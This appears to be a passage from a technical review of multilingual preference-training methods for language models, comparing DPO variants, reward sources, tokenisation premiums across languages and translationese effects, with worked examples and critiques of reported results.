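Several other methods create their own labels. Multilingual alignment-as-preference optimisation (MAPO), from 2024, does this for reasoning problems. According to Tran and colleagues, a translation model scores reasoning in a weaker language for consistency with reasoning in a stronger one, and the more consistent reasoning becomes the chosen response. This method suits problems with one line of argument better than requests for advice, where two good answers may have little in common. Yang and colleagues note that the translation model can handle only short texts.

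Language imbalance driven rewarding (LIDR), an earlier method by the same five authors as implicit cross-lingual rewarding, assumes that a model writes better in English than in Spanish. For Spanish prompts, the model translates its own English answer into Spanish, and this translation is always preferred to the answer it wrote directly in Spanish. For English prompts, the direct English answer is preferred to one translated from Spanish. Dang and colleagues found the opposite for translated answers, which their reward model usually ranked lower than direct ones. Whether the translation is better depends on how well the direct answer is written. Dang and colleagues used a strong multilingual model to write the direct answers, whereas LIDR is meant for a model that writes Spanish badly. As that model improves, LIDR's rule becomes less reliable, and in Yang and colleagues' tests most languages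 got worse in the second round.

Tran and colleagues take labels from the model's hidden vectors. Answers with the same meaning in different languages tend to have similar vectors in the middle layers. Their simpler method, multilingual self-alignment (MSA), scores a Spanish answer by its average cosine similarity to ten English answers to the same question:

r = average over i of sim(h(y), h(y_en,i))

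This score is highest for answers that resemble the English ones, including answers that are themselves in English. LaCoMSA adds a correction from the last layer, where vectors differ more by language:

φ = sim(h_last(y), c_es) − sim(h_last(y), c_en)

score(y) = r × σ( 0.5 × (φ − r) )

Here c_es and c_en are average vectors for Spanish and English text, so φ is positive when an answer is closer to Spanish. Suppose an English answer has r = 0.95 and φ = −0.3, and a Spanish answer has r = 0.85 and φ = 0.3. MSA ranks the English answer higher. With the correction, the English answer scores 0.33 and the Spanish answer 0.37, so the Spanish answer ranks higher.

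All these methods then train with DPO. The table compares them on the same English-trained Llama 3 8B, using length-controlled win rates on X-AlpacaEval. The middle columns show averages across Spanish, Russian, German and French.

| Method | Four languages, round 1 | Four languages, round 2 | English, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.0% | 11.0% | 17.2% |
| LIDR (best of two rounds) | 12.7% | 12.7% | 18.7% |
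| Implicit cross-lingual rewarding | 15.5% | 17.5% | 21.2% |
| MSA | 9.1% | 1.5% | 26.0% |
| LaCoMSA | 17.1% | 17.5% | 22.8% |

MSA taught the model to answer almost everything in English. After two rounds, it answered in the right language less than 1.5% of the time for each of the four languages. On Multilingual MT-Bench, MSA's Russian score rose from 6.0 to 8.2 in the first round, even though the share of answers in Russian fell from 57% to 30%. GPT-4o scores each answer on this benchmark without a target-language answer for comparison. CLO would have penalised the English answers directly, because its labels always favour the language of the prompt.

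LaCoMSA raised the share of answers in the right language to between 84% and 94%. Tran and colleagues report that it beats implicit cross-lingual rewarding after two rounds, with 19.1% against 18.2%, but that lead comes entirely from English, and the two methods are level in the other four languages. Some of each method's gain may come from answering in the right language more often, since the starting model used the wrong language about a quarter of the time.

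### An English-trained reward model

The labels can also come from a separate reward model. In their CroCo experiments, Zhang and colleagues used one trained only on English preferences but built on the multilingual Qwen3-8B. They translated 20,000 prompts into six languages and sampled 64 answers per prompt from each policy. They used the highest-scoring answer as the chosen response. For the rejected response, they used the answer whose score was closest to two standard deviations below the mean, because earlier work in English had found that this worked better than using the lowest-scoring one.

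Zhang and colleagues argue that an English-trained reward model is enough because it only has to rank answers within a language. Their formal description of the multilingual dataset is consistent with this, since it pools pairs from each language. But their main multilingual experiment has exactly the same results as one version of their prompt-language test, in which each pair mixes languages and the prompt is in the same language as the chosen answer. The main pairs therefore appear to mix languages too, in which case the reward model's scores must also be comparable across languages. For EuroLLM-9B, the scores are roughly comparable, since their averages differ between languages by at most 0.9, compared with a spread of about 6 within each language.

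The team also trained on one language at a time, which shows whether mixing languages matters. The table gives the average change in EuroLLM-9B's score on tests of knowledge, comprehension and grammar. The last column leaves out Italian, whose results were erratic.

| Training | Seven languages | Without Italian |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on translated answers, one language | −3.1 | −2.3 |
| DPO, one language | +0.7 | +0.2 |
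| DPO, all languages together | +0.4 | +0.7 |

DPO on preference pairs in a single language avoided the damage that SFT did, and mixing languages made little difference on these tests. English pairs did about as well as translated ones. Across the six other languages, DPO gained 0.38 points on average with English pairs and 0.85 with pairs translated into the test language. Without Italian, the averages are 0.60 for English pairs and 0.30 for translated pairs, so Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that translating the data helps depends on Italian.

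In open-ended conversation, the multilingual version of EuroLLM beat the original in all seven languages, winning 54% to 58% of comparisons with one judge and 51% to 57% with another. Separate models for Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh also beat the original. The results for the smaller Tiny Aya depended more on the judge, and it lost slightly in English and Danish with one judge.

EuroLLM improved less when it trained on Tiny Aya's answers instead of its own. Zhang and colleagues infer that a model needs to learn from its own answers. But Tiny Aya is a weaker model whose answers had lower rewards, so poorer answers could also explain the difference.

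CroCo also tried online DPO, in Danish only, and found no clear gain, while ordinary DPO gained about 0.6 points. This seems to contradict Dang and colleagues, who found that online training was much better. However, their ordinary DPO pairs came from other models, whereas CroCo's came from the policy itself. Most of the benefit of online training may come from using the model's own answers, which CroCo's ordinary DPO already does. The two studies also used different online algorithms and tests.

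### Learning to adapt from a few pairs

A team with 100 preference pairs in Romanian and thousands in other languages could use the larger datasets to find a better starting point. Lin, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment*, do this with model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML). Ordinary joint training looks for parameters θ with a low average loss across languages. MAML looks for parameters that have a low loss after a training step in each language:

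L_meta(θ) = average over languages ℓ of L_ℓ( θ − α∇L_ℓ(θ) )

L_ℓ is the DPO loss for language ℓ, and α is the step size. Suppose that θ is a single number and two languages have losses of ½(θ − 1)² and 2(θ + 1)². Joint training settles at θ = −0.6, where the average loss is 0.80. With α = 0.2, one separate gradient step for each language reduces the average to 0.42. MAML settles at θ = 0.6, where the average loss is 2.60, but the same procedure reduces it to 0.13. MAML starts closer to the first language's optimum because one step covers only 20% of the distance to that optimum, compared with 80% for the second language.

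With 100 pairs in the target language, MAML followed by DPO improved win rates over the baselines by up to 33.4%. The benefit shrank with more data. The table gives win rates against the untrained BLOOM 7.1B.

| Target language and pairs | DPO on target only | Joint training, then DPO | MAML, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, 8,000 | 64.9% | 56.9% | 65.2% |
| Romanian, 8,000 | 59.1% | 63.0% | 64.5% |
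| French, 40,000 | 67.4% | 73.7% | 71.4% |
| Romanian, 40,000 | 65.3% | 69.6% | 67.3% |

With 40,000 pairs, joint training did better than MAML, but for Gemma 3 270M, a much smaller model, MAML was still better.

The choice of training languages made little difference. When the target was French, training on Romance languages worked no better than training on Vietnamese, Indonesian, Arabic and Hindi, or on Chinese, Bengali, Malayalam and Kannada. In detoxification, by contrast, languages close to English benefited most. The way the preference data was made may explain why the choice mattered so little. The main dataset, Okapi, has pairs in 26 languages, but Dang and colleagues report that its creators translated the answers into English and had ChatGPT rank them, so the preferences in every language come from ChatGPT's rankings of English text. Lin and colleagues computed win rates with reward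 models trained on the full preference data, so the win rates measure agreement with those preferences and may not reflect what French or Romanian speakers prefer.

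## How do tokenisation and translation distort the log-ratio?

The log-ratio of a response is a sum with one term for each token:

log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) = sum over t of log( π_θ(y_t|x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t|x, y_<t) )

Here y_<t is the part of the response before token t. A Yoruba answer can take several times as many tokens as its English translation, so its log-ratio can be a sum of several times as many terms. Most multilingual preference data also come from translation, and a model can learn to recognise patterns typical of translated text.

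### Token counts for the same text

A tokeniser gives frequent strings their own tokens and splits rare ones into pieces. If its training text is mostly English, it keeps most English words whole and breaks up words in other languages. A language's tokenisation premium is the number of tokens a text needs in that language divided by the number it needs in English.

In *Inherited Weights*, Câmara (2026) counted the tokens in 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The table gives premiums for two model families on which Lee and colleagues tested CLO, and for a 2024 OpenAI tokeniser.

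| Language | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 | OpenAI o200k |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 1.72 | 1.65 | 1.28 |
| Korean | 2.46 | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Swahili | 2.02 | 1.98 | 1.42 |
| Bengali | 5.38 | 5.32 | 1.69 |
| Yoruba | 4.75 | 4.24 | 3.14 |

The premium also depends on the text. Câmara cites a count in which Yoruba has a premium of 2.37 on Python tutoring material with the OpenAI tokeniser. The tokeniser can matter more than the language. Serval (2026), in *The Invisible Language Tax*, found that Khmer news takes 2.4 times as many tokens as English with Gemma 3, 8.5 times with Llama 3 and 14.3 times with a Mistral tokeniser. Unequal training data is only part of the cause, since *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) reports wide differences even between tokenisers with equal amounts of training data and vocabularies of equal size.

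### An equal change per token

Suppose an answer takes 100 tokens in English, 200 in Swahili and 400 in Yoruba. Each language has its own preference pair, and training raises the log-probability of every chosen token by 0.1 and lowers that of every rejected token by 0.1. With β = 0.1, the results are:

| Language | Tokens per response | Gap between log-ratios | Margin | Weight in the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
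| English | 100 | 20 | 2 | 0.12 |
| Swahili | 200 | 40 | 4 | 0.02 |
| Yoruba | 400 | 80 | 8 | 0.0003 |

The Yoruba pair has almost stopped contributing to the gradient, although its token probabilities have changed no more than the English ones. Early in training, all three pairs have a weight of 0.5. The gradient is also a sum over tokens, so the Yoruba pair, which has more tokens, can contribute more than the others at that stage.

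In a bilingual pair, the margin depends on the token counts of answers in two languages. Suppose training makes every token of both answers about 10% more likely, perhaps because the model has learned the answer format. The log-ratio is then 10 for the English answer and 40 for the Yoruba one. After the Yoruba prompt, where the Yoruba answer is chosen, the margin is 3 and the weight is 0.05. If the same increase occurs after the English prompt, where the English answer is chosen, the margin is −3 and the weight is 0.95. CLO would then give the English prompt most of the weight, even though the per-token likelihood of both answers has risen equally.

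However, it is an assumption that training changes the log-ratio by the same amount for every token. If one tokeniser keeps a word whole and another splits it into four pieces, doubling the word's probability adds 0.69 to the log-ratio either way. The later pieces of a word are often nearly certain once the model has produced the first, so their probabilities have little room to change. How much tokenisation distorts the margin therefore depends on how training spreads its changes over tokens, which can't be worked out from a token count.

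### CAPO's relative reward margin

Confidence Aware Preference Optimization (CAPO) adds a ratio of rewards to the loss. *CAPO* argues that the difference between two rewards doesn't capture how strong a preference is. Rewards of 5 and 4 differ by as much as rewards of 1.2 and 0.2, but the first pair has a ratio of 1.25 and the second a ratio of 6. Under the Bradley–Terry model, however, this ratio is meaningless because the level of the rewards is arbitrary. Adding 10 to both rewards in the second pair changes no preference, but it lowers the ratio from 6 to about 1.1.

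The method removes the reference policy and uses log-probabilities as the rewards:

L_CAPO = −log σ( β [ log π_θ(y_w|x) − log π_θ(y_l|x) ] + α × log π_θ(y_w|x) / log π_θ(y_l|x) )

The last ratio is the relative reward margin. The team set β to 0.1 and α to 2.0. The table gives worked examples of one pair that the policy ranks correctly and one that it ranks wrongly.

| Log-probability of chosen | Log-probability of rejected | β × difference | Ratio | Argument of σ |
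|---|---|---|---|---|
| −80 | −100 | 2.0 | 0.80 | 3.6 |
| −100 | −80 | −2.0 | 1.25 | 0.5 |

Because log-probabilities are negative, CAPO's ratio of log-probabilities falls as the chosen response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, contrary to the paper's description. For most long responses the ratio is close to 1, so the new term acts much like a bonus of 2 on every pair. When the two responses are equally likely, this bonus alone cuts the loss from 0.69 to 0.13. CAPO's lower training loss therefore doesn't show that the model has learned more.

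The formula's gradient also has the wrong sign for short, likely responses. The derivative of the argument with respect to the chosen log-probability is β + α / log π_θ(y_l|x), which is negative when the rejected log-probability is above −20, so training makes the chosen response less likely. CAPO's training data are single sentences, and a 20-token translation at −0.8 per token has a log-probability of −16, which is above that threshold. Raising α to 3 would move the threshold to −30, which might help explain why accuracy fell sharply when α went above 2.

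### Does DPO favour some languages?

The paper argues that the same example gives a larger DPO margin in English than in Nepali, and that this biases training towards languages that need fewer tokens for the same text. It gives no Nepali data or token counts to support this. DPO margins start at zero in every language, and an equal change per token produces a larger margin in the language with more tokens. Even if Nepali margins were smaller, DPO would give the Nepali pairs more weight, because the weight falls as the margin grows.

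The ratio would not remove the difference between the languages either. If the log-probabilities are −40 and −50 in English and twice those values in Nepali, the ratio is 0.8 in both languages. It therefore adds 1.6 to both arguments, raising the English one from 1 to 2.6 and the Nepali one from 2 to 3.6, so the gap between them is still 1.

The experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and the 800 pairs of raw and corrected machine translations described earlier. The table gives scores out of 10 on Multilingual MT-Bench.

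| Language | Before training | DPO | SimPO | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7.83 | 8.12 | 6.49 | 8.08 |
| Chinese | 6.55 | 6.60 | 6.87 | 7.62 |
| Average of German, Italian, French, Spanish and Japanese | 6.96 | 6.98 | 7.06 | 7.23 |
| Average of all seven | 7.03 | 7.09 | 6.95 | 7.40 |

CAPO has the best average, but nearly half of its lead over DPO comes from Chinese. In Serval's counts for Llama 3, Chinese has a premium of 1.31, lower than that of German, Italian, French or Spanish. If CAPO worked by correcting for token counts, we would expect Chinese to gain the least.

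The other results are weaker. On news summaries, CAPO beat DPO in six of eight languages, with win rates of at least 56% in four of them. But with only 50 summaries per language, the standard error is about 7 points. On an instruction-following test, the strict score rose from 23% to 29% in Japanese and changed by one or two points in English, Spanish and French.

CAPO's main reported result is a 16% improvement in reward accuracy over DPO, and 33% over DPO with an NLL term. Reward accuracy here is the ranking accuracy described earlier, which ignores the reference policy. CAPO's loss optimises this measure directly and DPO's does not, so the test favours CAPO. CAPO may be a somewhat better loss on this small dataset, but the experiments don't show that tokenisation is the reason.

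### Dividing by length

A more direct remedy is to divide each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response. SimPO does this with log-probabilities, and MPO does it with its safety gap. In the bilingual example, both averages are then 0.1, so the margin is zero.

Averaging the log-ratio over tokens makes it much smaller, so β has to be larger. *Limite 1B* (2026) uses a β of 5. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) multiplies the ordinary β by the typical response length in the training data. With an ordinary β of 0.1 and a typical length of 200 tokens, the new β is 20. This is equivalent to using a β on the summed log-ratio of 0.2 for a 100-token English answer and 0.05 for a 400-token Yoruba one.

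Dividing the implicit reward by response length breaks its link to the RLHF objective. The result is (r − β log Z(x)) / |y|, so the partition function cancels only if the two responses have the same number of tokens, which is rare for a Yoruba answer and its English translation.

Dividing the log-ratio by the number of tokens also reduces the influence of the tokens that determine the response's language. Raising the probability of the first Yoruba token from 1% to 90% adds 4.5 to the summed log-ratio, but only 0.011 to the average over 400 tokens. If training changes the probabilities of whole words, rather than tokens, by equal factors, then the sum was already fair and dividing by tokens penalises Yoruba.

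Results with normalised losses are mixed. In *FuseChat-3.0* (2025), a version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 47.3 overall with length-normalised DPO and 46.2 with ordinary DPO, with the largest gains in maths and code. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) found that normalisation significantly hurt its own variant of DPO on two chat benchmarks, and noted that normalisation effectively lowers β.

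CAPO omits length normalisation on the grounds that it penalises languages with more tokens, but the paper's scores give this little support. SimPO, which normalises by length, scored below DPO overall only because of English. Over the other six languages, it averaged 7.03 and DPO averaged 6.91.

*The Token Tax* (2025) found that accuracy fell as tokens per word rose, across ten models and five subjects. But languages whose text splits into more tokens also tend to have less training data, so their low scores are hard to attribute to tokenisation.

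### When the label identifies the translation

Translated text often keeps the word order, idioms and sentence patterns of its source. Linguists call this translationese. Its effect on preference training depends on which response contains it.

In Dang and colleagues' non-English pairs, the rejected response was usually a translation, so a program that could only recognise translations would agree with 91% of the labels. This was partly deliberate, because the team wanted to steer the model away from translationese. But the untranslated answers also came from a model with better multilingual training, so the pairs don't distinguish better phrasing from better content.

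Zhao and colleagues translated both responses for MPO, and *Dicta-LM 3.0* did the same with 150,000 preference examples in Hebrew. This removes the shortcut, because both responses contain translationese, but the model then has only translated text to learn from.

In CLO, no pair contrasts translated Swahili with natural Swahili, so the preference terms cannot discourage translationese, which the NLL term reinforces.

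DPO can train a model to avoid translationese if the pairs are built for that purpose. In *Do Large Language Models Have an English "Accent"?*, Guo, Conia and colleagues (2024) used responses written in Chinese as the chosen ones and made the rejected ones by translating the same text into English and back. They discarded pairs in which the two responses were too similar or too different. They then measured how far the models' sentence structures were from those of human writers. On question answering, this distance fell from 12.2 to 9.4 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 12.3 to 10.8 for Qwen2 7B. Changes were smaller for vocabulary and for essays. Scores on a Chinese knowledge test rose very slightly.

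These measures are automatic, and annotators had told the team it was hard to judge naturalness from single texts. The method also needs native responses, and Guo and colleagues could not find a suitable dataset even for French.

### Native speakers' judgements in Norwegian

*Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues, 2025) took a model with extensive Norwegian pretraining and compared SFT on machine-translated responses with reinforcement learning on the model's own responses. Five native speakers compared the fluency of answers to 100 prompts. With ties counted as half a win, the reinforcement learning model won 67.5% of the comparisons.

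The team tested more variations with an automatic fluency score, which agreed with the annotators' clear preferences 85.5% of the time. SFT on translations from a 72.7-billion-parameter model scored 85.7, compared with 75.5 for a 3.3-billion-parameter translator and 68.2 for a 0.1-billion-parameter one. When the team translated just the 1,000 examples used for a short SFT stage before reinforcement learning, the final score fell from 94.2 to 91.0.

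The judge that supplied the rewards did not need to write good Norwegian. Rewards from one judge with a fluency score of 39.0 were used to train a policy that scored 93.1. This is encouraging for languages without a fluent judge, but the policy was fluent in Norwegian from the start, and a model with hardly any Yoruba would not be fluent in Yoruba.

The comparison changes the training algorithm as well as the data, and it doesn't include DPO. Its result still fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that DPO improved EuroLLM more when the preference pairs came from EuroLLM's own answers.

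### A reference policy that barely knows the language

A reference policy that is weak in Yoruba gives every Yoruba answer a low probability. DPO subtracts the reference log-probability, so the log-ratio still starts at zero. During training, however, the same log-ratio can represent a large improvement in one language and almost none in another. At β = 0.1, for example, raising a chosen answer's log-ratio to 30 adds 3 to the margin in both languages, however much the answer has improved.

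| Answer | Tokens | Reference log-probability per token | Typical token probability, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 100 | −0.5 | 0.61 → 0.82 |
| Yoruba | 400 | −3.0 | 0.050 → 0.054 |

If the probabilities of the rejected responses have not changed, both pairs now have a weight of 0.05, so DPO will make little further change based on either. The English answer has become much more likely at each step, while the policy still gives the Yoruba one a very low probability.

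A weak reference model can also favour text that reads like a translation. *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (2026) found that language models often give machine-translated Swedish a higher probability than a human alternative. Larger models did this less, and a version of Llama 3 8B adapted to Swedish did it less than the original. The KL penalty would keep a policy close to such a reference, so the preference labels would have to outweigh this bias.

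There is little direct evidence on how this affects DPO. Yang and colleagues used an implicit reward to grade answers in five languages. When its reference was the model from before DPO, instead of the policy from the previous round, the length-controlled win rate rose from 16.7% to 18.2%. The choice of reference evidently matters, but this experiment varied the reference's preference training, not how well it modelled the language. Testing the effect of language would require training the same policy on the same Swahili pairs with two references, one trained on much more Swahili than the other.
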